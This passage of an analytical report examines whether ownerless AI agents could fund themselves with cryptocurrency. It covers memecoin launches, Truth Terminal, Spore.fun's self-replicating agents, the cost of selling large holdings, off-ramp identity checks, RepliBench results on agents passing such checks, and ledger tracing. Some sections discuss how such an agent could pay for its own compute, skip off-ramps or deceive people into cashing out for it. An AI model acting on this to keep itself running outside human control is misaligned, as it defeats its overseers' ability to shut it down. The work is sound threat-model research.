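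Many holders sell early because the same sale brings in less after graduation, as the last two rows of the table show. The price does not change at graduation, but the imaginary 30 SOL disappears, so the new pool is shallower. Marino and colleagues argue that this gives creators and early buyers a reason to sell just before graduation, which can prevent the token from graduating.

### What happens to most tokens

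People and bots created 655,770 tokens on pump.fun in September 2025. Of these, 4,338 (about 1 in 151) graduated, taking a median of 4.4 minutes. Only about 6 percent of tokens ever held more than 20 SOL ($4,000) of buyers' money, and 72 percent never reached 30 trades. The 72 percent figure is the best available measure of abandonment, since most of these tokens never had much of a market.

Fraud is harder to count. Marino and colleagues define a "dump" as a price drop between trades that is more than four times the token's normal variation. They found at least one dump in 92 percent of tokens with 30 or more trades. A dump can be a planned fraud, but it can also be one early buyer taking a profit in a tiny market, so 92 percent is far too high an estimate of fraud.

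Pump.fun does prevent rug pulls, a common fraud in which a creator withdraws the money from a token's pool, because token creators there don't control the pool. On Uniswap v2, an Ethereum exchange where creators supply the pool themselves, three of the same researchers classified about 88 percent of tokens launched in late 2024 as manipulation schemes.

Marino and colleagues do not report what share of traders made money. It would be hard to measure, because traders spread their purchases over many addresses and then sell from one. Several of the most profitable addresses had never bought anything. The researchers did test a simple strategy, however, which is to buy when x reaches a certain level and sell at graduation. The price rises with the square of x, so a buyer who enters at x and loses everything if the token fails breaks even only if

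chance of graduation > (x ÷ 115)²

A buyer who enters at x = 80 profits on average only if the token's chance of graduating is above 48 percent. Only 35 percent of the tokens that passed that level graduated, so the average loss is about 27 percent. Buying at x = 50 or x = 100 also loses money on average. Real traders can do better by selling before a token fails, but only if someone else buys.

Launching many tokens and learning from the results may not help an agent succeed. The most successful frequent creator in the first half of the month launched 107 tokens, of which 9 graduated, about 13 times the average rate. But when Marino and colleagues followed the 100 most successful creators into the second half, only about 0.5 percent of their new tokens graduated, slightly less than the average. Much of the earlier success was probably due to luck or a passing fashion.

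Figures for 2026 are less reliable. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026) examines launches from May 12 to June 10, 2026. The platform does not notify analysts when a token completes its curve, so those who infer graduations by checking the site's lists at intervals can get them wrong. An earlier version of the paper reported that the graduation rate fell by a factor of 3.18 between two periods. The September 2025 counts come directly from the blockchain, so they avoid the errors of periodic checking.

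### Truth Terminal and GOAT

The most famous case of an AI making money from a token is Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, built it by further training the open model Llama 70B on his conversations with Claude Opus. Its posts mixed crude jokes with an invented religion based on an old internet meme. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024.

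The bot had discussed launching a token before one existed. It told Andreessen that it would sell the token only to people who had interacted with it enough, and users began replying to its posts hoping to qualify, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*.

In October 2024 someone else created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin named after the bot's religion. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that the bot issued GOAT itself, but Horowitz and Andreessen credit an anonymous developer. Lazar (2024) also says in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that an unknown person created the coin.

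According to Lazar, an X user then asked the bot for a Solana address so it could receive some GOAT, and the bot posted one. It ended up with about 1.93 million tokens, roughly 0.2 percent of the supply, and promoted the coin to its followers. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reports that GOAT's market value came close to $300 million within about a week.

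The bot's GOAT was worth $1 million when the token traded at 52 cents. The price then plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. It recovered to 85 cents by October 25, which made the holding worth about $1.64 million. Hu and Rong put GOAT's peak market value at $1 billion that December, when the same number of tokens would have been worth about $1.9 million.

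Truth Terminal could not spend any of this because it could only produce text. Ayrey chose which posts it replied to and removed racist ones. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he also said that he selects among the bot's possible outputs. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes him as writing that the bot's wallet "is managed by me" until a legal entity can take over. According to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, both Ayrey and a council must approve withdrawals from Andreessen's grant. Ayrey himself had also received 1.25 million GOAT as gifts, worth over $800,000 in late October.

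People soon sent the bot dozens of other memecoins in the hope that it would promote them. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* puts the wallet's total at around $40 million at one point, of which GOAT made up only about $1.5 million. (It dates this to April 2024, which must be a mistake because GOAT did not exist yet.)

The largest known sale, on January 21, 2025, was of another of these gifts, a memecoin called Fartcoin. Ayrey and the bot's financial committee accepted an anonymous private offer, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would disturb the market. CryptoRank reports that 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet, and Amaral (2025) puts the sale at $25 million. That is about $1.67 per token, close to the market price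 before news of the sale, so the $25 million may be the tokens' quoted value rather than the amount the buyer paid.

Part of the money went into buying more GOAT, so the holding grew. A new foundation took on the bot's legal and development support, with the stated goal of eventually making it autonomous. By then the bot had become rich on paper without launching a token, making a trade or signing a transaction. Strangers had supplied the coins, and people had negotiated the sale.

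### Spore.fun

Spore.fun tried to leave more of the work to the agents. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computers with TEEs, launched it on December 25, 2024. Each agent kept its keys in a TEE, issued its own token on pump.fun, promoted it on X and was supposed to pay for its computing out of the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a market value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. One that failed to do so in a set time, such as 14 days, had to delete itself and send any remaining money to a common fund.

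Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025, studying posts and blockchain records and interviewing two of the developers. The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants were gone. The original agent's token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

That balance would pay to run a model for 13 years at $1 an hour, if the agent could spend it. Hu and Rong don't say how much of it was in the agent's own token, which would lose value if the agent sold a lot of it. They also don't publish the agents' income and computing costs, so it is unclear whether even the surviving agent covered its costs from trading rather than from an early rush of buyers.

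The worst threat came from snipers, the traders and bots that watched the parents' public wallets. When a parent launched a token for its offspring, snipers bought the cheap early supply in the same block, leaving ordinary buyers with nothing worth having. Snipers wiped out the first generation of launches. The developers then changed the code to spread the money across seven possible launches and keep the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary users complained that this cheated them, since they could buy a token that the agent then abandoned. In a third version, the agent tested launches one at a time and published the address only when the buying looked natural.

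Humans wrote these defenses, which Hu and Rong consider crucial to the survival of later generations. The developers could also end any agent with a kill switch. X had power over the agents too, because it limits the number of posts, can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic, and requires a verified phone number from users of its developer tools.

Adam's and Eve's tokens attracted large sums almost immediately, before either agent had done much to earn them. Hu and Rong conclude that hype affected the agents' survival more than any trait in their design. Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun as evidence that self-funding agents are not hypothetical, but only one of its 14 agents survived five months, and it had its developers' help, so the experiment supports a weaker claim.

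### Dependence on the market's mood

Both projects began when buyers were unusually eager. Marino and Juels cite a report that the combined market value of tokens related to AI agents rose above $70 billion. People had not paid in most of that sum and could not have taken it out, just as the token valued at $82,200 has only $17,000 behind it.

The enthusiasm faded, and Hu and Rong mention a "meme-coin winter" during their study. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) reports that the share of new pump.fun tokens that graduated peaked at just under 2 percent a day in the last three months of 2024 and averaged 0.66 percent in September 2025. Comparing a daily peak with an average exaggerates the decline, but even during the boom at least 98 percent of new tokens failed to graduate.

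A stronger model could help an agent write funnier posts and detect snipers sooner, but rival agents could use the same model to compete for the same buyers. Truth Terminal also benefited from being new, which a later bot can't copy. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of agents with their own websites and online accounts, found that agents have "almost no way to actually earn" in the open world. An agent that does attract buyers has to sell while they are still interested, but a large sale can drive them away.

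## Selling large holdings: liquidity, slippage and volatility

Wallet software usually values a holding by multiplying the number of coins by the latest price, as pump.fun does for a token. Someone who sells a large amount will get less than that. How much less depends on liquidity, which is how much people can trade without changing the price much. The difference matters for an agent that holds most of the supply of its own token, but is negligible for one with $100 of ether.

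### The loss in a liquidity pool

The loss is easiest to calculate for a constant-product pool, where someone who sells d ETH into reserves of x ETH and y USDC receives y · d ÷ (x + d) USDC. At the quoted price of y/x, the same ether is worth y · d ÷ x. Dividing the first amount by the second gives x ÷ (x + d), the fraction of the quoted value that the seller receives, so

loss = 1 − x ÷ (x + d) = d ÷ (x + d)

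In a pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC with no trading fee, the results are as follows:

| ETH sold | Quoted value | USDC received | Loss | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20,000 | 19,802 | 1% | $1,961 |
| 100 | $200,000 | 181,818 | 9% | $1,653 |
| 1,000 | $2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% | $500 |
| 10,000 | $20,000,000 | 1,818,182 | 91% | $17 |

No sale can bring in more than 2,000,000 USDC, because the pool has no more to pay out.

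Selling the 100 ETH in ten batches of 10 brings in the same total if nobody else trades in between. But if arbitrage traders bring the pool's price back to $2,000 after each sale, the seller receives 198,020 USDC instead of 181,818. With a token that trades nowhere else, the seller has to wait for new buyers to bring the price back up.

### Ten quintillion tokens for $2 million

An extreme case was the November 2026 attack on Fusionist, a gaming company. Fusionist's ACE token belongs to the company's own blockchain, and a bridge (a system that moves value between blockchains) issues copies of it on BNB Chain. The attacker used the bridge's power to create copies and sold them for USDT. White's early count, in *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million*, was around 10 quadrillion new tokens, which brought in about $1 million as the price collapsed. CoinLab's *Fusionist bridge hack explained* gives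 a later count of more than 10 quintillion tokens and about $2 million.

CoinLab's figures imply a price of roughly 7 cents for genuine ACE. At that price, 10 quintillion tokens would have had a quoted value of about $700 quadrillion. BNB Chain had only 53.7 million ACE before the attack, and the pools soon ran short of USDT. The attacker's last batch, by far the largest, sold for about 1,516 USDT.

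Other traders did better because the bridge was still exchanging copies for genuine ACE one for one. They bought copies for about a hundredth of a cent each and converted them. CoinLab reports that they emptied the bridge of about $3.7 million worth of ACE, and that one trader turned $40 into about $17,670.

In a similar attack on another bridge, Hyperbridge, thieves created one billion counterfeit DOT tokens when the price of DOT was about $1.22. Value the Markets' *Hyperbridge Exploit* reports that they sold the tokens for about $237,000, or 0.02 percent of the quoted value. A legitimate owner selling that many real tokens into the same pools would have received about as little.

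### Order books and the square-root rule

Large exchanges use order books, which are lists of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A big sale uses up the best offers to buy and then moves on to lower ones. Traders therefore split large orders into many small ones and wait for new offers to arrive. For orders split in this way, a simple rule fits data from stocks, futures and bitcoin fairly well:

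impact ≈ Y · σ · √(Q ÷ V)

An order's impact is how far it has moved the price by the time it is complete. The impact equals Yσ√(Q/V), where Q is the size of the order, V is the market's daily trading volume, σ is the typical daily price change, and Y is a constant close to 1. If an order equals 10 percent of daily volume, the price typically moves 3 percent a day, and Y = 1, the impact is 3% × √0.1, or about 0.95 percent. The seller's average loss is about two-thirds of that, because the first pieces sell before most of the fall.

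Price impact grows with the square root of order size, so an order four times as large has only twice the impact. The rule is less reliable when an order approaches or exceeds a full day's volume, and it does not apply when someone sells everything at once.

### How much different markets can absorb

The useful measure for a sudden sale is depth, the total value of the orders within a certain distance of the current price, often 1 percent. *Crypto Market Sheds Weak Volume to Build Firm Support* gives average depths for four large coins in 2026. The last column below assumes that half of each total is offers to buy. The figures for the two pools come from the constant-product formula.

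| Market | Depth within 1 percent | Sudden sale that lowers the price by 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | $100.5 million | About $50 million |
| Ether | $74.2 million | About $37 million |
| SOL | $40.8 million | About $20 million |
| XRP | $34.6 million | About $17 million |
| Pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC | $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| Newly graduated pump.fun token with $17,000 in its pool | $170 | About $85 |

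*Crypto Market Sheds Weak Volume to Build Firm Support* (2026) appears to use the 1 percent band, since its bitcoin figure is close to other estimates for that band. This depth is spread across exchanges. CryptoSlate's *How institutions made Bitcoin a weekday market* puts bitcoin's depth at around $30 million on Binance and $16 million to $20 million on Coinbase, so a seller with an account at only one exchange can sell much less at once.

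Large stablecoins differ because their issuers redeem tokens for dollars, at least for approved customers. Basis Desk's *Talos* (2026), a summary of data from the trading platform Talos, reports that the supply of USDC fell by $1.1 billion in one week of November 2026. Redemptions on that scale suggest that holders can sell much more USDC than order books alone could absorb, as long as the issuer can pay.

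Depth also changes quickly. Basis Desk reports that bitcoin's depth fell to $72 million on November 9, about a third below its usual level. Talos found that bitcoin's price moved by an average of 0.30 percent when depth was below $84 million and 0.18 percent when it was above $105 million. Thin markets may cause larger price movements, but the firms that post most of the orders also withdraw them when they expect large movements.

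Both happened on October 10, 2025. Many traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices, and exchanges automatically sell such a trader's position when losses have used up most of the collateral. Those sales pushed prices down further and triggered more sales. Digital Today (2026) reports that exchanges liquidated $19 billion of positions and that some smaller coins fell by 40 to 80 percent. According to Amberdata's *The Liquidity That Vanished*, orders within 0.1 percent of the price fell from $48 million to $26 million during the cascade and had recovered only to $29 million three months later. An agent that had planned its sales around the previous day's depth would have had little more than half of that depth to sell into.

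### Selling slowly

A holder who sells gradually can lose much less to slippage than one who sells suddenly. 01 Capital's *Bridge Exploits Expose Cross-Chain Vulnerabilities as Bitcoin Stabilizes Above $61,000* (2026) gives bitcoin's reported 24-hour trading volume as $27.5 billion. If the price typically moves 3 percent a day, the square-root rule predicts that selling $50 million over a day would lower the price by about 0.13 percent, compared with the 1 percent expected from a sudden sale. Some exchanges inflate their volumes, but even if only a tenth of the reported volume were genuine, the impact would be about 0.4 percent.

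The German state of Saxony sold a much larger amount in 2024. Between June 19 and July 12, it used several exchanges and trading firms to sell 49,858 bitcoin, seized in a case against a film piracy site, for about €2.64 billion ($2.9 billion). Bitcoin's price fell by about a tenth over those weeks, and the state received roughly a tenth less than the coins' quoted value at the start.

Under the square-root rule, the sales explain only part of that fall. At the November 2026 volume, an order of $2.9 billion would move the price by about 1 percent, or 3 percent if only a tenth of the volume were genuine. The failed exchange Mt. Gox began returning bitcoin to its customers in July, which made traders expect more selling. Anyone could also watch on the public ledger as the state's coins moved toward exchanges, and sell first. Bitcoin was back near its June 19 price within about ten days of the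 last sale.

Spreading a sale over more days does not always reduce its total impact on the price. Over T days, the typical price change grows with √T and the trading volume grows with T, so the two effects cancel in the formula. Selling more slowly helps to the extent that the price recovers between sales.

For a cautious estimate, suppose bitcoin's genuine volume is $2.75 billion a day and a seller limits itself to 1 percent of it. The seller could sell $27.5 million a day, or about $825 million in 30 days. Each day's sales would lower the price by 0.3 percent if it recovered fully each night, while the month's sales would lower it by about 1.6 percent if it never recovered. Ether has about three-quarters of bitcoin's depth, which suggests that a seller could sell roughly $600 million of it a month.

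Under the same limit, the seller of a small token that trades $50,000 a day and typically moves 20 percent could sell only $15,000 in a month, with an impact between 2 and 11 percent. This assumes trading stays steady all month, but most memecoins lose their buyers much sooner. A private sale is another option, as with Truth Terminal's Fartcoin, but large private buyers usually want a discount.

Selling slowly is also risky because the price may fall before the sale is complete. At a daily volatility of 3 percent, someone who sells an equal amount of bitcoin each day for 30 days faces a typical gain or loss of about 9.5 percent (3% × √(30 ÷ 3)). That is several times the price impact the seller is trying to avoid, so a seller that cannot absorb a loss of that size should finish sooner.

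These estimates also assume access to exchanges that check identities. An agent limited to on-chain pools could sell less, though other traders would refill the pools and so pass some of its sales on to the wider market. These limits matter little for an agent with a few thousand dollars of bitcoin or ether, but they seriously constrain selling the proceeds of large thefts or fortunes held in small tokens.

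### Paying dollar bills from a bitcoin treasury

Even a treasury small enough to sell instantly can lose purchasing power. *Current price of Bitcoin for October 23, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) gives a price of $86,446 for September 23 and $81,546 for October 23. Hostetler's page for November 20 gives $61,322, and the page for December 2 gives $59,818, which is 31 percent below the September 23 price. The price briefly fell as low as $56,085 on the night of November 20, according to Slashdot's *Bitcoin Drops to $56,085, a Two-Year Low, in Worst Month Since 2022* (2026).

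Suppose an agent starts with one bitcoin on September 23 and has to pay a $10,000 server bill on three of these dates. Ignoring fees, it has to sell more bitcoin each time:

| Date | Bitcoin sold for the bill | Bitcoin left |
|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 0.116 | 0.884 |
| October 23 | 0.123 | 0.762 |
| November 20 | 0.163 | 0.599 |

On December 2, the remaining bitcoin is worth about $35,800. If the agent had changed everything into dollars on September 23, it would have $56,400 left after the same bills. The difference of about $20,600 would have paid for two more months of bills.

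The agent could also have been lucky. Bitcoin stood at $62,829 on August 14, according to Hostetler's page for that date, and rose 38 percent by September 23. But a loss of the same size may leave the agent unable to pay its host, while a gain only adds to its savings.

Holding several native coins offers limited protection because they tend to fall together. Basis Desk reports that bitcoin fell 8.3 percent, SOL 13.2 percent and ether 15.5 percent in one week of November.

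### Stablecoins and the March 2023 break

The usual remedy is to convert income to stablecoins soon after receiving it. This replaces the risk of a falling coin price with the risk that the issuer cannot or will not redeem the stablecoins.

USDC holders faced that risk in March 2023. Circle, which issues USDC, had $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on Friday, March 10. Losing the whole deposit would have left about 92 cents in reserves for each token. Yet USDC traded as low as about 87 cents on Saturday, because banks were closed and holders could not count on redeeming their tokens before Monday. On Sunday the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits, and by Monday the price was close to a dollar again.

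An agent that needed $10,000 when USDC was at its lowest price would have had to sell about 11,500 USDC. One that could wait until Monday would have lost almost nothing, and one whose supplier charged a fixed number of USDC would have paid the usual amount. Splitting the money between USDC and USDT would have helped, since USDT kept its value that weekend, but it would not have protected an agent from a problem that affected both issuers.

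Stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens, so an agent may prefer bitcoin or ether despite their volatility. It could compromise by keeping a month or two of expenses in stablecoins and the rest in bitcoin or ether. With bills of $10,000 a month, it would have at most $20,000 exposed to a freeze, and a sudden fall in bitcoin would not immediately stop it from paying its hosting provider.

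## Cashing out and spending cryptocurrency directly

An agent with 5,000 USDC can convert it into bank money through a service called an off-ramp, or pay a supplier that accepts USDC. Governments have concentrated their checks on off-ramps. These checks are a bigger obstacle for an agent than for a person, because bank money has to go into an account that belongs to a person or company.

### What a regulated exchange does with a deposit

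The usual off-ramp is an exchange. Its procedures vary by country and company, but turning 5,000 USDC into dollars generally works like this:

1. The customer opens an account. The exchange collects a name, address and date of birth and a picture of an identity document, often with a face scan, and checks the name against sanctions lists. A company must also say who owns it.
2. The exchange gives the customer a deposit address and waits for the blockchain to confirm the transfer.
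3. Screening software looks up the sending address, and often the addresses that funded it, in a database of addresses linked to crime.
4. If the software raises an alert, staff may hold the money and ask where it came from. They may also have to report it to the authorities.
5. If nothing is wrong, the customer sells the tokens and the exchange pays the dollars into a bank account, normally one in the customer's own name.

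Fees at large exchanges are usually 1 percent or less, so a customer selling $5,000 of cryptocurrency would usually receive at least $4,950. The bank receiving the money must also check the customer's identity. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, cites the US rule that a bank's procedures must let it form a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. An agent with no person or company behind it would therefore fail the identity checks at both the exchange and the bank.

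Exchanges have not always done these checks properly. Binance let many customers trade with only an email address until August 2021, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Coinbase agreed to a $100 million settlement with New York's financial regulator the same year, after building up a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts.

Screening also depends on how much risk an exchange accepts. *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common score from 0 to 100 that off-ramps would check before paying out. The score would be high for money that comes mostly from approved wallets and low for money linked to known criminal addresses. Each country would set its own threshold.

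They don't specify a formula, but the score could be the percentage of a wallet's received funds that came from approved wallets. A wallet that received 9,000 USDC from approved wallets and 1,000 USDC from an address linked to a theft would score 90, so an off-ramp with a threshold of 80 would pay out and one with a threshold of 95 would refuse. The whole wallet gets one score because a stablecoin contract records only the wallet's balance, not individual tokens. Bitcoin keeps each payment received as a separate unit, so an off-ramp could score the units individually.

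In the strictest version that Aldasoro and colleagues consider, off-ramps accept money only if every wallet it has passed through belongs to someone who has proved their identity, which would shut out an ownerless agent entirely. The most permissive version rejects only money linked to a list of bad addresses, so an agent that earned its money honestly would pass, although somebody would still have to open the exchange account for it.

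### Brokers, marketplaces and cash machines

Over-the-counter brokers trade directly with a customer at an agreed price, which suits orders too large for an exchange's order book. Established brokers check identities as exchanges do, and often turn away orders below about $100,000. They normally include their fee in the price they quote. Nobody knows the size of this market, because the blockchain shows only the cryptocurrency side of each trade.

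Some informal brokers run fewer checks on their customers. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned two Chinese traders for laundering more than $100 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. In 2025 it cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, from the US financial system. The Treasury said Huione had laundered at least $4 billion since 2021, partly through an online marketplace where such brokers advertised.

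Peer-to-peer markets match individual buyers and sellers. The site typically holds the seller's coins until the buyer's bank transfer or other payment arrives. Paxful, one of the largest, handled nearly $3 billion of trades from 2017 to 2019 and earned about 1 percent of that, according to US prosecutors. It pleaded guilty in December 2025 to charges that included conspiring to run the business without effective controls against money laundering.

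Cryptocurrency cash machines are expensive. Since 2025, California has capped their fees at $5 or 15 percent, whichever is greater, so converting $1,000 there can cost $150. The state also limits each customer to $1,000 a day. Many machines only sell cryptocurrency. Most recorded abuse involves scammers who persuade victims to put cash in. The FBI received almost 11,000 complaints about the machines in 2024, with losses of about $247 million.

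The last group consists of exchanges that knowingly serve criminals or make little effort to keep them out. Garantex, which was run largely from Moscow, processed at least $96 billion in transactions from 2019, according to the US Justice Department. Most of that may not have been criminal. The US sanctioned Garantex in April 2022, but it stayed open until police from several countries seized its website and servers in March 2025. A successor, Grinex, soon took over many of its customers.

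Some off-ramps have weak controls, and enforcement against them can take years. But they help an agent less than they help a human criminal, because a person has to collect the notes from a cash machine, and a broker or peer-to-peer buyer has to send the bank money to someone's account. An agent working for a criminal can use the criminal's account, but an agent that nobody wants to keep running would have to recruit or deceive someone to collect or receive the money.

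### What cryptocurrency buys without a bank

An agent can avoid conversion altogether if its suppliers accept cryptocurrency. The two things it needs most are a model to run on and a server. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models and take cryptocurrency, and they note that some cloud services do too. Practice varies among sellers, but the usual position is as follows:

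| Purchase | Who accepts cryptocurrency | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Some resellers of many companies' models | Usually a login but no identity document; some developers require one for certain models |
| Hosting | Smaller hosts and decentralized networks such as Akash | Often only an email address; large cloud companies usually want a bank card and phone number |
| Domain names | Some registrars, including Namecheap | Name and contact details, with confirmation by email or phone |
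| Freelance work | Individual workers, and some payroll companies | Payroll companies check both sides; a private agreement may involve no check |
| Gift cards | Specialist online resellers | Often none for small purchases |
| Cards funded with stablecoins | Card companies and their partner banks | Yes, much as for a bank account |

Crypto cards work at far more shops than the other options, because any shop that takes Visa or Mastercard receives ordinary money and need not know that cryptocurrency was involved. The off-ramp is built into the card, since the card company sells the customer's stablecoins when the customer pays. MetaMask, a self-hosted wallet, offers a card that spends directly from the user's address, but the user still has to pass an identity check to get it.

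An agent can also use gift cards to buy from ordinary shops, but each card works only with certain retailers and usually has a modest maximum value. The agent could not use them to pay an electricity company or a landlord.

The first two rows of the table may be enough for a small agent. If it spends $1 an hour on a model and, say, $10 a week on a server, it needs $178 a week and could pay all of it in stablecoins. It could still lose those accounts, because a host or reseller that lets customers sign up with an email address can ask for an identity document later or close the account if it receives complaints.

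### How widely merchants accept it

Accepting cryptocurrency has become much easier for shops. In 2025 Shopify began letting merchants accept USDC, and the payment company Square began letting its US sellers accept bitcoin. In both cases a payment company can convert the payment so that the merchant receives ordinary dollars.

Merchants may be able to accept cryptocurrency even if customers rarely pay with it. In the Federal Reserve's survey of US households for 2024, about 8 percent of adults had held or used cryptocurrency in the past year, but only around 2 percent had used it to pay for something or send money. Payment counts are a poor substitute for a survey of merchants. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) mentions 13 million payments by AI agents on the XRP Ledger, a blockchain associated with the company Ripple, but as the x402 data showed, such totals can include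 many payments that never reach an independent seller.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) found cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods with stablecoins without cashing out, but concluded that data on wider purchases remains limited. The report puts the total value of stablecoins at more than $300 billion. That total includes stablecoins that traders hold between trades and that savers use to hold dollars, so it doesn't show how much people spend on purchases.

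### Companies that refuse agents

A shop may block an AI agent even if the agent has money the shop accepts. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, about two weeks after its launch in September 2026. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

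Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself as an AI agent while browsing. Meta answers that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods and that the user approves every purchase. But the user gives that approval inside Muse, so Amazon cannot tell who is buying or whether that person agreed, as Daodu points out. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep rival assistants away from its customers.

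JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in. Hong (2026) explains in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* that the bank blocks agents that try to log in with customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorize through approved providers. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in or make transactions either, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese news report. The brokerage Charles Schwab plans a controlled connection that would let outside models read balances and investment research but not transfer money.

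The companies object to software using a customer's account when they can't reliably tell whom it represents. This is not a ban on cryptocurrency, but paying in USDC would not solve the problem. Unlike an ownerless agent, Muse has a user with a name and a bank account. If companies turn away agents like Muse, they are unlikely to accept an ownerless agent unless it can pass for a human customer.

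Several proposals would link each agent to a person or legal entity. x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof, lets a website require an agent to prove that it represents someone who has verified a government ID and given a biometric signature. *How to Count AIs* suggests that agents transact through legal entities called "A-corps" and prove the connection with a signed credential. Each check would take an estimated 100 to 300 milliseconds, so speed should not be a barrier. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm finds out who operates an agent, which legal person is ultimately responsible for it and how much it may spend. The firm would have to repeat these checks because an agent's model or tools can change after approval.

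In August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets for AI agents in which identity is optional (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Site owners who mainly want to be paid may accept this, especially for data that costs a cent, but shops that have to deal with fraud and returns have more reason to require a name.

### Whether identity checks stop agents in tests

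Models struggled with identity verification in RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues that Allen and colleagues cite. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced RepliBench and has since published newer results.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, whose tasks include passing the identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto a new machine and keeping access to it.

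These results make identity checks look less like a lasting barrier, but they do not show that agents can open real bank accounts. AISI does not give a separate score for identity checks, so a model could do well overall and still fail them. The tasks are also simpler than real ones. A real exchange may compare a face scan with a document, notice that many applications come from the same device, and review the account again months later.

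An agent also has to complete several steps in a row. If it had an independent 60 percent chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). Retrying would improve its odds, although a failed identity check can alert the company. But the models in these tests are more than a year old, so current ones would probably score higher.

Tests of what a model can do alone also leave out the simplest way past an identity check, which is to have a person open the account. Even then, the check gives investigators a name to start from.

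### Do off-ramps matter less as stablecoins spread?

FATF is watching whether stablecoins become so widely accepted that people can buy goods and services with little or no use of off-ramps. If that happened, much of the spending would bypass the checks at exchanges. How widely stablecoins are accepted so far depends on what the holder wants to buy.

A thief who wants to buy a house or a car still needs an off-ramp in most places, especially for large sums. The average smart-contract theft in Huang and colleagues' collection was $2.1 million, enough to pay the small agent's weekly bill of $178 for more than 200 years. A person who stole that much would want to spend it on something else, but an agent whose only goal is to keep running might not, so off-ramps are a much weaker control on the agent.

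An agent can pay its host in a cryptocurrency such as USDC, but the host probably has to convert the tokens at an exchange to pay wages, taxes and electricity bills. The exchange knows who the host is and can screen the address that paid it, but it never learns who the agent is. The exchange accepts honestly earned money as usual, but if the agent stole the money and its address is already flagged, the exchange may hold the deposit. The host then has a reason to turn the agent away.

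As more businesses accept cryptocurrency, a check on the money's history therefore replaces a check on the spender's identity. If the host's own suppliers and staff took USDC, that check would come later or not at all. Aldasoro and colleagues want users to check coins before accepting them, and suggest that coins with a suspicious history might trade at a discount. That would extend screening beyond off-ramps, but it would not reveal who controls a wallet with a clean record.

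Authorities trying to stop an ownerless agent from paying for its own operation would have to act through the companies that sell it computing and model access. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Such a rule would not cover an independent foreign host that rents out its own machines and accepts USDC.

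## Tracing funds on public ledgers

An exchange can flag a stolen deposit only if someone has already identified the thief's addresses. The ledger contains no names, so analysts combine it with information from other sources. The companies Chainalysis, TRM Labs and Elliptic do this work for exchanges and police forces.

### From an address to a name

Suppose a thief's Bitcoin address, A, holds 0.8 bitcoin of stolen money. Bitcoin keeps each payment received as a separate unit, and a sender has to spend each unit whole. Any money left over normally comes back to the sender as change, often at a new address. The thief makes this transaction, in which the missing 0.0001 bitcoin is the fee:

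| Money in | Money out |
|---|---|
| 0.8 from A | 1.0 to C |
| 0.5 from B | 0.2999 to D |

An analyst could get from A to a name as follows:

1. Spending both units takes the private keys of A and B, so one person probably controls both. The analyst puts the two addresses in a group, or cluster.
2. Either C or D probably received the change. A payment of 0.2999 would have needed only one of the two units, while a payment of 1.0 needs both. D is therefore the likely change address and joins the cluster.
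3. The analyst finds out who owns C. She once made a small test deposit at an exchange, and the exchange later spent that deposit together with money from C, so C is probably the exchange's address. Records that police seize from criminal services provide more labels. A drug market's database might show that B's 0.5 bitcoin was a withdrawal by one of its sellers.
4. She stops following the money at C, because the exchange pools its customers' deposits and the coins that leave the pool may belong to anyone.
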